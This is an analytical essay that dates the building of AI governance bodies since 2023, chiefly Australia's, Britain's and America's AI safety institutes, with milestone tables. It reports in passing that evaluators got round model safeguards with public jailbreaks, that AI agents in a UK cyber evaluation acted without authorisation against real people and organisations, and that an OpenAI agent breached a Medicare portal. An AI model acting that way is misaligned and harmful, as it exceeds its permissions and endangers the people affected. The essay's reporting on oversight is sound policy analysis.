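# How fast AI governance institutions have been built since 2023, and what that shows about achievable pace

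## What was built since 2023, and how to date its progress

AI governance institutions are the public bodies, agreements and laws through which governments try to learn what advanced AI systems can do and to influence how companies build and release them. Nearly all that deal with the most capable systems date from 2023 or later. Since then governments have founded institutes to test AI models, linked them in an international network, held a series of summits and, in the European Union, passed a law with a supervisor to enforce it. Their record is evidence of how quickly governments could build an institution able to coordinate states and AI developers if AI were advancing very fast.

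The question matters because of an argument that well-behaved AI would make political agreement easier. States and companies often fail to reach agreements that would leave all of them better off, because bargaining is slow, each side hides what it knows, and nobody trusts the others to keep their word. Some people who write on AI safety argue that AI systems that reliably do what their users intend would ease much of this, since they could look for terms that every party prefers to conflict, negotiate for their users, and watch for breaches afterwards. On this view, once engineers can build such systems, people could bargain their way to good outcomes on most remaining problems, including the pace of AI development itself.

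But an agreement needs institutions to enforce it. Two governments that accept a limit on the training of AI models need an inspector whom both will admit, staff who can interpret what the inspector finds, and some consequence for whoever cheats. An AI adviser may draft the terms in an afternoon, but it cannot give itself entry to a data centre or a legal right to a company's records. The Lowy Institute's *AI needs trust*, an Australian commentary of September 2026, makes a similar argument that AI arms control, like nuclear disarmament, will fail without means to check commitments. So the coordination argument helps only if the institutions exist when people need them or can be built quickly enough. A defender can reply that capable AI would speed up institution-building too, and it probably would for drafting and analysis. It is much less clear whether it would speed up budgets, recruitment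 and the consent of reluctant companies, and the years since 2023 are the best evidence there is on how long those take.

### The bodies and what they can do

The institutes deal mainly with frontier models, the most capable general AI models at a given time. Their main tool is evaluation, a structured test of what a model can do or how well its safeguards hold. According to Eastern Eye's *UK AI Security Institute Exposes the Most Dangerous Behaviours of Advanced AI*, researchers usually remove many of the public version's restrictions, give the model hard problems such as finding software vulnerabilities, and pass the findings to the developer. Evaluation by an outside body before the developer releases the model is called pre-deployment testing.

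Britain moved first, setting up the Foundation Model Taskforce in 2023. The taskforce became the AI Safety Institute that November and is now the AI Security Institute. It tests frontier models, does research and exchanges information with other governments, but it does not approve or ban models. The United States also announced its own institute in November 2023 and placed it inside NIST, the federal standards agency, to develop evaluation methods and test models with developers' consent. The Trump administration renamed the US institute CAISI in 2025 and CAISSI in 2026.

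The International Network of AI Safety Institutes began in November 2024 and has ten members. It aims to make their evaluation methods comparable, partly through joint tests. In December 2025 it changed its name to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Governments and companies have also met at a series of AI summits, held at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023, in Seoul in May 2024, in Paris in February 2025 and in New Delhi in February 2026. The summits produce declarations and pledges but have no permanent staff to follow them up.

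The European Union passed a law, the AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024 and whose duties begin in stages. Among other things, it covers general-purpose AI models, which can perform many different tasks and be built into many products. The AI Office, set up within the European Commission in 2024, supervises these models. In July 2025 the Commission published a voluntary code of practice, drafted by independent experts, that sets out how providers can show compliance with some of the Act's duties.

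Most of the testing outside the EU rests on voluntary agreements. Developers often give institutes access to their models under a memorandum of understanding, a statement of intent that usually has no legal force, and they can stop doing so. In September 2026, as ITPro reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models from UK's AI Security*, Anthropic did not give the UK institute its Mythos 5.1 model before release, and later that month the White House reportedly asked Anthropic and OpenAI to hold back further models until US authorities had tested them. By October, Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, had announced that the institute was evaluating the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. But he cautioned, in remarks that The Indian Express carried in *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*, that a country that relies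 on someone else's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

Binding power is legal authority to compel information, access or changes, backed by penalties. It takes longer to create than a voluntary agreement because a legislature has to pass a law and officials then have to work out the details, while an agreement needs only two willing signatories. But an institution with binding power doesn't depend on the goodwill of the companies it examines. Any estimate of how fast an institution can be ready has to specify whether it will have binding power or rely on voluntary agreements.

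### Milestones and lags

Governments tend to speak of an institute as existing from the day a minister announces it. Between that day and useful work lie several separate events, and eight of them leave enough public trace for an outsider to date:

1. Announcement: a government publicly names the body and its job.
2. Money or legal basis: a budget line, a formal decision or a statute exists.
3. Head appointed: someone holds the post, as opposed to an advert for it.
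4. Technical staff in post: people who can run evaluations or judge technical documents have started work.
5. Access to models or documents: a developer has handed over something that the body could not have obtained as an ordinary customer.
6. First finished product: the body has issued an evaluation, a report, a code or a decision.
7. Binding power first used: the body has compelled somebody to do something. A power that sits unused in a statute does not count.
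8. Still working two years on: two years after the announcement the body still has its staff, its access and its job.

Bodies don't have to reach these milestones in order. A regulator may have legal powers long before it has staff who can use them, and an institute may publish before it has any privileged access.

A lag is the time between a start date and a milestone:

lag = milestone date − start date

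Public records rarely give exact days, so many lags can only be stated as upper or lower bounds. If the earliest record of a new head is a news report from May, the head took up the post by the end of May, and the lag is at most the time to that date. If a body has not reached a milestone when the record stops, the lag is longer than the time elapsed by then. Leaving these unfinished cases out of an average would make institution-building look faster than it is, because slow cases are the most likely to be unfinished.

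An advocate can get almost any figure for how long an institution took to build by choosing the start and end dates. Counting from the day it opened leaves out earlier recruitment and procurement. Counting from the announcement is fairer, but officials may have prepared for months beforehand, and they would not have those months if they were founding a body in an emergency. Counting from the first international pledge includes the preparation, but also long stretches when nobody was working on the institution. The announcement is the best default, since almost every body has one and it has a firm date. Where there was an earlier pledge, the lag from that date is worth reporting too.

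The choice of end point matters as much. The most useful one for comparing bodies is working capacity, which means that the body does the job it was founded for, with its own staff, on real cases. A body that has only appointed a head, or only published a report it paid someone else to write, has not reached working capacity. An institute founded to test models reaches it when its own staff have tested real frontier models, and a regulator reaches it when it has made decisions about real companies. This strict standard will understate the progress of a body that does valuable coordination or advisory work from its first week, but a looser one would count announcements as technical work.

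The UK institute, the US institute and the Network have all changed their names, so an analyst needs a rule for when to reset a body's start date. A body that keeps the same staff, budget and job under a new name keeps its start date. Resetting it at every renaming would make all these bodies look young and quick. If a government abolishes a body, or gives the successor a different job, the successor gets its own start date and the old body counts as one that did not last. Losing staff or access does not change the start date. The analyst records the milestone as lost, with a date, and measures the time needed to win it back as a separate lag. An analyst who never records losses will keep crediting a weakened institute with what it could do in its best year.

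### Australia's institute as a worked example

Australia's AI safety institute is a convenient small case because it came late, had several earlier examples to copy, and is well documented in official papers. The law firm Bird & Bird, in *Australian Government to establish AI Safety Institute*, dates the announcement to 25 November 2025. In *Establishment of Australian AI Safety Institute*, the two responsible ministers, Ayres and Charlton (2025), gave the institute the job of evaluating emerging AI capabilities, sharing information and supporting timely action on risks. They promised technical assessments and published research but did not say how much funding it would receive. When a journalist asked for a figure, Ayres pointed to the government's coming mid-year budget update and said he expected the institute to be "up and running early in 2026".

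In an internal brief written shortly before the southern summer holidays, the Department of Industry, Science and Resources (2026), the institute's parent, wrote that the institute's international work and the beginnings of its monitoring of risks and harms were already in place. The rest would take several months of recruitment and computer procurement, with a slowdown over December and January. In-house testing of frontier AI was to start by 30 April 2026. A near-identical brief from the department lists the set-up work, including organisational design, staffing and the computing needed for tests. Under the department's plan, the institute would lack its central function, testing, for its first five months, although parts of it could already be called operational.

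The money came in the December 2025 budget update. A table that the Department of Industry, Science and Resources supplied to the Senate shows A$29.8 million over four years from 2025–26, and A$7.9 million a year from 2029–30. Press reports usually give A$29.9 million, probably because of rounding. Dudley-Nicholson reports in *AI on a budget*, written for the news agency AAP, that only A$3.5 million of this was for the first financial year. Her figure for the UK institute is 120 million a year, which is sixteen times the Australian four-year average of about A$7.5 million if both are in Australian dollars.

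Finding a head took longer. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources was advertising for a general manager by 13 January 2026, seven weeks after the announcement. By May it had appointed Kate Conroy, who led work on responsible AI at the Royal Australian Air Force. A departmental spokesperson confirmed the appointment to ABC News (2026) that month, saying Conroy's team "is working to establish" the institute, although the planned starting date for in-house testing had already passed. The government did not publicise the appointment, and the independent senator David Pocock asked why at a Senate hearing some weeks later. Conroy's title was general manager for AI governance, and ABC News reported that she kept her air force role, so a strict reader could dispute that the institute had its own head. But the government clearly regarded her as its leader, so her appointment can count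 as the milestone.

At the same Senate hearing, Ayres said that the institute was still recruiting. The next firm evidence on staff is *AI Safety Forum*, a speech by the assistant minister, Charlton, which was online by 7 July 2026. He said that the team included people who had worked at the UK institute and at Google DeepMind, and that Paul Salmon, a safety scientist, would start that month as research lead. This is enough to show that the institute had technical staff in post. Charlton also claimed that the institute was already testing frontier models with technical partners "in its first month of operations".

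Access to models has the weakest evidence of any entry. Charlton named no model, developer or result, and testing "with technical partners" leaves unclear how much of the work the institute's own staff did. Testing alone doesn't show special access, since anyone can test a model that is on public sale. The Australian AI Safety Institute's *About us* page mentions memorandums of understanding with frontier AI labs, but not which labs or what they provide. The British Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *UK and Australia pact on fast-moving AI security risks* announced an agreement of 25 May 2026 under which the two countries' institutes share information on frontier capabilities and may exchange staff. Australia signed a similar agreement with Canada that month. These agreements save Australia from having to invent its own methods, but it still needs developers' consent for access.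 Access can fairly be recorded as claimed by July 2026 but not yet demonstrated.

The Australian AI Safety Institute released what it calls its first publication, *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, on 10 August 2026. It is a framework for the risks that arise when AI agents belonging to different organisations interact. The institute commissioned the Gradient Institute, a research organisation, and credits it with the work. Australia has also taken part in the Network's joint tests, but those began before the Australian institute existed, so they cannot mark its progress.

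The table below shows the lags between these dates, rounded to the nearest half month. The last column counts from the Seoul summit of May 2024, because Ayres described the institute as a commitment that Australia had signed up to there.

| Milestone | Date | From the announcement | From the Seoul pledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Announcement | 25 November 2025 | 0 | 18 |
| Money | December 2025 | about 1 | about 19 |
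| Head appointed | by May 2026 | at most about 6 | at most about 24 |
| Technical staff in post | by 7 July 2026 | at most 7.5 | at most 25.5 |
| Access to models | claimed by 7 July 2026 | at most 7.5, if the claim holds | at most 25.5, if the claim holds |
| First finished product | 10 August 2026 | 8.5 | 26.5 |
| Binding power first used | not by 10 November 2026 | more than 11.5 | more than 29.5 |
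| Still working two years on | falls due 25 November 2027 | unknown | unknown |

How long Australia took depends on the start and end points chosen. Charlton's figure was less than a month, counted from the start of operations to the first test. The first publication came eight and a half months after the announcement and well over two years after the Seoul pledge. On the stricter standard of working capacity, the earliest defensible figure is about seven months, and it relies on a minister's word that the institute's own staff were doing the testing. If the standard also requires a published evaluation by those staff, none had come to light by November 2026, so the lag had to be counted as ongoing. Requiring a published evaluation seems safer for anyone who plans to rely on such a body, though it may be unfair to an institute that has good reasons to keep test results confidential.

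Dudley-Nicholson notes that Australia's institute replaced an AI advisory body that the government had announced in 2024 and expected to work on mandatory rules for AI. Advising on mandatory rules is a different job from testing, so under the principle set out above, the institute's progress is dated from its own start. This leaves the earlier body out of the institute's record, and someone should count it separately as a start that led nowhere.

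The institute advises regulators but is not one itself, and binding power looks set to go to a new regulator instead. In September 2026 Australians learned that an OpenAI agent had breached a government Medicare data portal in June. On 10 November the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, announced a new AI safety regulator with power to impose significant penalties. Companies would have to report security incidents and allow independent evaluation of their models. Information Age reports in *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* that the institute would carry out those evaluations and the regulator would punish breaches. If parliament agrees, developers could no longer refuse to let the institute test their models.

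That is still some way off. ASPI's *Trump backs AI self-policing as Australia moves to mandate incident reports* (2026), a digest from an Australian security think tank, reported in early October that the government hoped to introduce its AI legislation before the end of the year. According to Mayger's *Australia to set up AI safety regulator with powers to penalise companies* (2026), officials were still writing it on the day of the announcement. Prins Ralson, the head of the Australian Computer Society, asked where the plan provided for people to do the testing. The regulator's progress should be dated from 10 November 2026 and the institute's from November 2025, even if the institute takes on a larger job.

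## The UK AI Safety Institute: how soon it could test models

The UK institute had no earlier body to copy, so its first months are the best evidence of how quickly a government can build a testing team from almost nothing. The government announced it in April 2023 as the Foundation Model Taskforce. Ian Hogarth, a technology investor, became chair in June. At that point the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which housed the taskforce, had one frontier AI researcher, Nitarshan Rajkumar, who had paused his doctorate in April to advise the secretary of state.

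On 7 September, eleven weeks into the job, Hogarth published a first progress report and renamed the body the Frontier AI Taskforce. The report (Frontier AI Taskforce, 2023) listed recruits from DeepMind, Microsoft and Redwood Research, an AI safety laboratory, and announced that Yarin Gal of Oxford would join as research director. It gave no headcount, only the team's combined experience of frontier AI, which had risen from three years to more than fifty. The increase looks large because the starting point was a single person, but it does show that the taskforce had technical staff in post within four and a half months of the announcement.

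At the Bletchley summit in November 2023, the government turned the taskforce into the AI Safety Institute. Hogarth (2024), in *AI Safety Institute*, his third progress report, describes this as putting the taskforce on a longer-term basis with a larger mission. According to the UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute*, the institute would build up evidence on the risks of the most advanced AI and supply technical tools for governance. The taskforce had been hiring people to evaluate those risks, and its chair and researchers stayed on, so April is still the right start date. The change of name to AI Security Institute in February 2025 doesn't alter that date either. Kyle (2025), then the technology secretary, told a parliamentary committee that the new name better reflected the institute's focus on risks with security implications.

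The date of the first test is less certain. The institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* puts the start of its evaluations in November 2023, but the report came out two years later. On 5 February 2024 Hogarth reported that the institute had taken on 23 technical researchers and begun pre-deployment testing, but he didn't name any model. The institute published its first results on 20 May, from tests in April 2024 on models that were already available to the public. By then its technical team had grown to more than 30, according to its *Fourth progress report* (2024). A month before publishing the results, it had released Inspect, its software for running evaluations, for anyone to use.

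The table below gives the lags in months, to the nearest half month, from late April 2023 and from the relaunch at Bletchley. A minus sign means the milestone came before the relaunch.

| Milestone | Date | From the announcement | From the relaunch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Announcement | April 2023 | 0 | −6.5 |
| Money | April 2023 | 0 | −6.5 |
| Head appointed | June 2023 | about 2 | about −4.5 |
| Technical staff in post | by 7 September 2023 | at most 4.5 | −2 or earlier |
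| Access to models | reported by 5 February 2024 | at most 9.5 | at most 3 |
| First published evaluation | 20 May 2024 | 13 | 6.5 |
| First published pre-deployment evaluation | 19 November 2024 | 19 | 12.5 |
| Binding power first used | not by 12 October 2026 | more than 41.5 | more than 35 |
| Still working two years on | April 2025 | 24 | about 17.5 |

When the institute launched in November 2023, it already had a chair, researchers and an evaluation programme, which had taken the previous half year to put in place. Its leaders have counted its age from different dates. In February 2024 Hogarth called the organisation almost eight months old, counting from his own arrival. *Our First Year*, by director Oliver Ilott and chief technology officer Jade Leung, celebrated a first anniversary in November 2024 and reported evaluations of 16 models in that year. Ilott and Leung weren't hiding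 anything, but a reader who takes the title literally will underestimate the time the institute needed to reach this output by six and a half months.

*Our 2025 year in review* (Beaumont, 2025) reported that the institute had tested more than 30 models by December 2025, 32 months after the announcement. The institute therefore seems to have tested about as many models in its second year under the new name as in its first, although it was still adding staff. Each evaluation had probably become longer, since Adam Beaumont, who had succeeded Ilott, also described deeper tests of cyber, chemical and biological risks and of how models behave when they act on their own.

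The fairest estimate is that the institute took nine and a half months to become able to test models. By then it had its own researchers to run pre-deployment tests, and Hogarth was reporting the tests as they happened. If only published results count, the figure is thirteen months. Australia had the UK's example to copy, but eleven and a half months after announcing its institute it had published no evaluation by its own staff.

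### Why it was quick

The taskforce received its initial funding, which the online reference site Longterm Wiki puts at £100 million, before it had a chair, so Hogarth could start hiring without waiting for a budget round. Later budgets are harder to establish because the taskforce's spending went into its department's ordinary accounts and Hogarth's progress reports contain no yearly figures. Longterm Wiki gives about £50 million a year. *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*, a New York Times article published in the Indian Express in May 2026, gives £360 million of government backing but does not specify the period. Spread over three years, that would be £120 million a year, which matches the 120 million that Dudley-Nicholson quoted when comparing Britain with Australia, if her figure was in pounds. If it was, the gap between the two institutes is wider than sixteenfold.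 None of these figures is an official annual budget, and the lowest and highest annual estimates differ by more than a factor of two.

The prime minister's support probably mattered as much as the money. Rishi Sunak had discussed the risks of AI with the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind in Downing Street in 2023, and Hogarth reported jointly to him and to the science secretary. Ilott came to the taskforce from Sunak's private office and had earlier run the Cabinet Office's Covid strategy team, so he knew how to get decisions made in Whitehall. The taskforce followed the usual Treasury spending controls and conflict-of-interest policy, and the department's most senior civil servant remained accountable for its money. Its speed seems to have come from being a priority within the ordinary system. Another government could copy that without new legislation, but a prime minister can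 give that much attention to only a few projects at once.

Hogarth came from outside government and knew the industry as an early investor in Anthropic, though he sold his stake to avoid a conflict of interest. He had to compete for staff with companies that paid far more than the civil service could. In 2026 the institute paid staff below its senior leaders up to £145,000 a year, and many had turned down multimillion-dollar packages to work there. Flexible terms helped him recruit. Gal kept his post at Oxford, David Krueger of Cambridge helped to plan the research, and the two founders of the non-profit Collective Intelligence Project agreed to come on secondment. Some appointments did not last. Krueger returned to academic work after about six months, and Rumman Chowdhury, whom Hogarth had announced as a research director in October 2023, had agreed by February 2024 to collaborate in some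 other way.

Much of the early expertise came from partner organisations. ARC Evals, a non-profit that had already tested OpenAI and Anthropic models before release, worked with the taskforce on risks just beyond the frontier. Trail of Bits, a security company, contributed knowledge of cyber risks. By early 2024 the institute had about two dozen researchers of its own and, according to AISI's *AI Safety Institute approach to evaluations*, 22 partners. These partnerships let it begin testing before it had built every test itself. It also did not have to buy a computing cluster first, because a data science team at 10 Downing Street helped provide computing power.

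The team's combined experience rose from just over 50 years in early September 2023 to 150 in November, but only to 168 by January. This pattern suggests that the team hired quickly to meet the deadline set by the summit, though it may instead be that the people most willing to join had already done so. Either way, the rate of those first months is a poor guide to later growth. In February 2024 Hogarth was aiming for 50 to 60 technical researchers by the end of the year, and in May he had a little over 30. The New York Times counted roughly 100 employees two years later, but that figure covers all staff.

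### Promised access and delivered access

The testing team also needed access to models. By September 2023 Anthropic, DeepMind and OpenAI had committed to giving the taskforce "deep model access", and at Bletchley nine companies agreed to let governments test their next models before and after release. The companies were slow to keep these promises. In February 2024 Hogarth wrote of testing models from leading companies, but in its May progress report the institute mentioned only one completed pre-deployment test, did not name the model, and promised to share more later. It may have been doing other work that was confidential. But for the first year, outsiders had only the institute's own statements as evidence that the companies were cooperating.

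The evaluations published in May 2024 tested publicly released models in four areas: cyber attacks, chemical and biological knowledge, safeguards, and the ability to act autonomously. To test cyber skills, AISI (2024) used "capture the flag" exercises, in which the solver has to break into a system and find a hidden piece of text. The testers gave each model a programming environment, a command line and file-editing tools, and for harder problems they added the specialist software a human competitor would use. The most capable models solved more than half of the problems aimed at high school students. In the safeguards tests, even basic "jailbreaks", prompts written to get round a model's restrictions, worked. These results show that the institute's staff could design and run serious tests, but they are little evidence of privileged access, since any competent group with an ordinary account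 could have done much of the work.

Better evidence came on 19 November 2024, when the institute published its first named pre-deployment evaluation, of an Anthropic model that it had tested jointly with the US institute. This was 19 months after the taskforce's announcement and a year after Bletchley. An evaluation of OpenAI's o1 followed a month later. The institute's access then deepened, and in September 2025 it credited Anthropic and OpenAI with supplying non-public tools and details of their safeguards. By the end of that year, the British government had memorandums of understanding with Anthropic, OpenAI and Cohere, all including commitments to work with the institute. The institute also had a new research agreement with Google DeepMind.

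The institute had its best access in the spring of 2026. When Anthropic announced its Mythos model in April and withheld it from the public because of its hacking ability, the institute was the only government body outside the United States to get it for safety testing. The institute published findings six days after the announcement. Hansard's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) records a minister telling the House of Lords in June that the institute had been one of a handful of organisations with access to both Mythos and a second Anthropic model, Fable, before their release.

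However, the institute's researchers do not receive information about how companies train their leading models. The institute keeps some results private because they contain sensitive material, and Ilott and Leung stressed that it never certifies a model as safe. A foreign government that wanted to rely on British findings would have to accept some of them without being able to check them.

### Two interruptions in 2026

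The institute lost part of its capacity twice in 2026, once by its own decision and once because of decisions made in the United States. On 28 July its security staff discovered that AI agents in a cyber evaluation had acted without authorisation against real people and organisations. The staff stopped all related tests within about an hour, and they also cut off internal access to the most capable models. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), published on 4 August, found no resulting real-world harm. The institute promised to tighten limits on internet access, monitor tests live and rethink how it designs them. It also planned an outside review by METR, which had been its early partner under the name ARC Evals.

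AISI kept its highest-risk cyber evaluations on hold until the promised changes were in place. On 1 October, it announced in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) that it could resume most evaluation activity. Several of its teams had worked on the changes, with help from the National Cyber Security Centre, the government's cyber defence agency. The interruption lasted 65 days, and "most" implies that some work was still on hold. Other testing had continued, since on 28 September the institute published an evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in simulations. The institute therefore lost part of its testing for about two months.

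Testing capacity can also go out of date. The institute had judged it acceptable to give earlier models open internet access during tests, and admitted that it had not revisited that judgment quickly enough as models improved. Precautions that were adequate when it reached working capacity in 2024 were no longer adequate in 2026. Anyone planning a similar body should allow for rebuilding its test environment repeatedly, and for periods when part of it has to shut down.

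Problems with model access overlapped with this pause. When Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 on 1 September, it left the British testers out of its pre-release evaluations for the first time. Henry de Zoete, by then the institute's director, wrote to the chair of a House of Commons committee that no organisation outside the United States had the model, but that the institute had tested GPT-6 Astra before release. According to CNA's *White House asks OpenAI, Anthropic to hold models from British testers*, Politico reported on 24 September that the White House had asked Anthropic and OpenAI to hold back new models.

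According to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*, the request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, which advises the president on cyber security. A US official gave two reasons: the companies are American, and US systems should be secure before foreign partners receive the models. Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency* notes that a British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg, but the companies did not. It is unclear whether the request explains the Mythos 5.1 decision. The US official called it the policy for "every new frontier model", yet OpenAI had let the institute test Astra weeks earlier. US officials may have finished reviewing Astra by then, or the policy may have been newer than the official implied.

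On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the administration had withdrawn the request, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026), and the next day Narayan, the AI minister, confirmed that the institute had access to the latest models. That was 18 days after the Politico report and about six weeks after the release of Mythos 5.1. But The Indian Express noted that Narayan did not list all the models, so restored access to Mythos 5.1 is unconfirmed. The institute has also tested GPT-6.2 Astra, the successor to GPT-6 Astra, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* (2026), and both models broke into its hardest simulated network.

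### What access by consent is worth

The six-week gap matters because AI improves quickly, even though it is short compared with the nine months it took to build the institute. The institute's measurements show that the length of cyber tasks AI can complete doubles every few months, so six weeks can be a good part of one doubling time. Unlike most government work, pre-deployment testing also loses value if it happens late. If testers receive a model after its release, they can still describe the danger, but the developer can no longer fix the problem before anyone encounters it.

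The institute is still quite useful without special access. With its staff, software and simulated networks, it can test any model on public sale, as well as open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. In July 2026, AISI found that two recent open-weight models performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. A government can learn from such tests what many people will soon be able to do, but not what the strongest unreleased system can do, which is what a body overseeing a rapid transition would most need to know.

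Legal power would solve only part of the problem. In November 2024 Ilott and Leung wrote that the government planned to put the institute on a statutory footing, which would give it more power and independence. When an MP asked in July 2025 whether it would receive statutory powers, Clark replied for the government that existing regulators should deal with most AI systems at the point of use (*AI Security Institute*, 2025). By October 2026 the institute was stating, in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (AISI, 2026), that it did not want to impose requirements on developers. A British statute could require a company to submit a model before selling it in Britain, but the US government could still refuse to let the model leave the country. A company facing conflicting demands from the two governments might keep its product out of Britain, the smaller market.

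Consent may work better than this suggests. Developers benefit from the arrangement because the institute finds weaknesses in their safeguards and reports them privately. The White House reversed itself within weeks, and Britain did not have to threaten anyone. The British government also tried to strengthen its bargaining position. In July 2026, according to Computer Weekly, a minister confirmed that the institute would become part of the Office for the Prime Minister and Cabinet, closer to the people who would have to negotiate its access.

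But getting access to models before release took a lot of bargaining. NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*, a Bloomberg report, cites the Telegraph's account that Narayan lobbied for the change. In his speech, quoted in The Tribune's *Build machines that serve us*, Narayan credited talks at the United Nations and a gathering of AI developers that King Charles hosted in Scotland. Britain could bargain this way because it is a close American ally with a testing body that American companies already valued. A country on worse terms with Washington could hire equally good researchers and still have no models to test before release. Britain could end up in the same position during a serious dispute with the United States over AI, when both countries would most need an inspector that neither could shut out.

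## The US AI Safety Institute: how it gained and lost capacity

American companies build most frontier models, so the US institute, unlike the UK's, has no foreign government standing between its testers and the models. It also took six and a half months less than the UK institute to go from its announcement to a published pre-deployment test. Its trouble came later, from its own government, which could rename it, replace its head or stop its reports without anyone else's approval.

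### From announcement to a joint test

The Department of Commerce announced the institute on 1 November 2023, the day the Bletchley summit opened. According to *A technical AI government agency plays a vital role* (2025), a commentary from the Brookings think tank, the institute's original job was to help develop standards for testing AI models and authenticating AI-generated content, and to provide environments where researchers could test for risks. NIST, which housed the institute, was well suited to this work. Since 2017 it had been testing facial recognition software that developers submitted voluntarily, and ranking the programs by how accurately they identified people of different ages, sexes and races.

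Elizabeth Kelly became director in February 2024, about three months after the announcement. That month the department also set up a consortium of more than 280 companies, universities and other organisations to help with guidelines. FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers* reports that the institute's funding was $10 million in each of the fiscal years 2024, 2025 and 2026. The UK taskforce reportedly began with £100 million, more than ten times the institute's annual funding, although the British money was not for a single year.

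On 29 August 2024 the institute signed memorandums of understanding with OpenAI and Anthropic. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, these set up a framework for the institute to receive major new models from each company before and after their public release. They also provided for joint research on evaluating capabilities and risks and on reducing those risks. The institute planned to work closely with its British counterpart to suggest safety improvements to both companies. The announcement mentions no minimum testing time and no right to delay a release.

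The first published result came 82 days later, on 19 November, when the US and UK institutes released their joint evaluation of an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They tested the model's biological, cyber, and software and AI development capabilities, and how well its safeguards worked. They also compared it with three older models, the previous Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1-preview and GPT-4o. Such a comparison helps to show whether a new model adds to what people can already do with existing ones.

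According to Brookings' summary of the findings, the upgraded model had improved in every area. The testers also got round its safeguards using publicly available jailbreaks, and the model "provided answers that should have been prevented". It was up to Anthropic whether to fix this before release.

The institute then published its evaluation of OpenAI's o1 on 18 December. It found o1 more capable than the comparison models in some areas and less capable in others. OpenAI had released the full model on 5 December, so people could use it for almost two weeks before the institute published its findings.

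The institute also needed expertise that it could not afford to employ. On 20 November 2024, the day it hosted the Network's first meeting, it announced a taskforce called TRAINS (Testing Risks of AI for National Security). NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* names the first members as the Defense Department, including the National Security Agency; the Energy Department and ten of its national laboratories; the Department of Homeland Security; and the National Institutes of Health. The institute chaired the taskforce. Members would contribute specialists and equipment, develop new evaluation methods, and carry out joint risk assessments and red-teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses. This work would cover subjects including nuclear, chemical and biological security, cyber security and conventional military capabilities. By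 May 2026 more than ten agencies were taking part.

The table below counts the lags in months from the announcement, to the nearest half month.

| Milestone | Date | From the announcement |
|---|---|---|
| Announcement | 1 November 2023 | 0 |
| Money | by 30 September 2024 | at most 11 |
| Head appointed | February 2024 | about 3 |
| Technical staff in post | by 19 November 2024 | at most 12.5 |
| Access to models | agreed 29 August 2024, in use by 19 November 2024 | 10 to the agreements, at most 12.5 to use |
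| First published evaluation, also the first pre-deployment one | 19 November 2024 | 12.5 |
| Binding power first used | not by 8 November 2026 | more than 36 |
| Still working two years on | 1 November 2025 | 24 |

By this count, the US institute took at most twelve and a half months to reach working capacity. It had a good deal of help from its British partner, which had been running evaluations for about a year and had already released its testing software. Because the two institutes published their first results together, an outsider cannot tell how much of the testing the American staff could have done alone.

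### An institute without a founding statute

The institute could start quickly because Congress did not have to pass a law to create it. President Biden issued an executive order on AI in 2023, and the Department of Commerce then created the institute at its own discretion inside an existing agency. An executive order is an instruction from the president to the government, and the next president can cancel it. In March 2025, Brookings still described the institute as established on a temporary basis.

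President Trump had already revoked Biden's order within days of returning to office in January 2025, and had told officials to review everything the government had done under it. The institute survived because the Department of Commerce could keep it going without the order, and the new commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, chose to do so. He could probably have closed it just as easily. In May 2025, Axios' *AI Safety Institute to be renamed Center for AI Safety and Leadership* reported that the institute had narrowly avoided major cuts by DOGE, the administration's cost-cutting body.

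In 2024 Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and several colleagues in Congress tried to establish and fund the institute through an appropriations bill. In February 2025 he promised to try again, and in June 2026 the House science committee unanimously approved his bill, H.R. 9363, which would make the institute permanent and give it $20 million a year. Obernolte thought the institute would need closer to $100 million. He offered an amendment for that amount but withdrew it, saying nobody could yet know exactly what the institute would require.

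At a hearing in July 2026, Michael Kratsios, the president's chief science and technology adviser, agreed that the institute could use more money. He said that people who can test models could easily earn more in the private sector, and that he wanted to recruit them for limited "tours of duty". By then the effort to write the institute into law had lasted at least a year and a half, longer than the institute took to go from being announced to publishing a test. The bill still had to pass both chambers.

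A statute would protect the institute's mission and existence better than its funding or leadership. Congress could define the mission in law and require the institute to publish its findings, and a president could not then abolish it by executive order. But Congress would still have to appropriate its funding, and a typical statute would not stop the president from forcing out the director.

### A new name and a different emphasis

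In June 2025 Lutnick re-established the institute as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), dropping the word "safety", which was still in the name Axios had reported a few weeks earlier. But an early draft of the announcement gave the institute largely the same responsibilities as before, its budget did not change, and it continued to chair TRAINS. Its start date therefore remains November 2023, and it was still operating two years later. It did lose staff. AP's November 2026 report *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* mentions departures but doesn't give their number or dates.

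The Trump administration also gave the institute new work. The AI Action Plan, the administration's strategy of July 2025, instructed it to collaborate with leading American developers. The plan also names the institute among the bodies that should include AI in incident response standards, in a passage quoted in the slide presentation *AI Incident Management* (Raunak and Cihon, 2026). The institute later worked on the statistics of evaluating language models. It also agreed to help the General Services Administration, which buys goods and services for federal agencies, evaluate AI at the point of purchase.

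The institute's published evaluations shifted towards Chinese models. After the o1 report of December 2024, the only models NIST names in its list of the institute's output are Chinese: several from DeepSeek in 2025, DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026, and later GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3 from Z.ai. The US government can use evaluations of these open-weight models to judge how close its competitors are, but they are not evidence that American developers were still handing over models before release.

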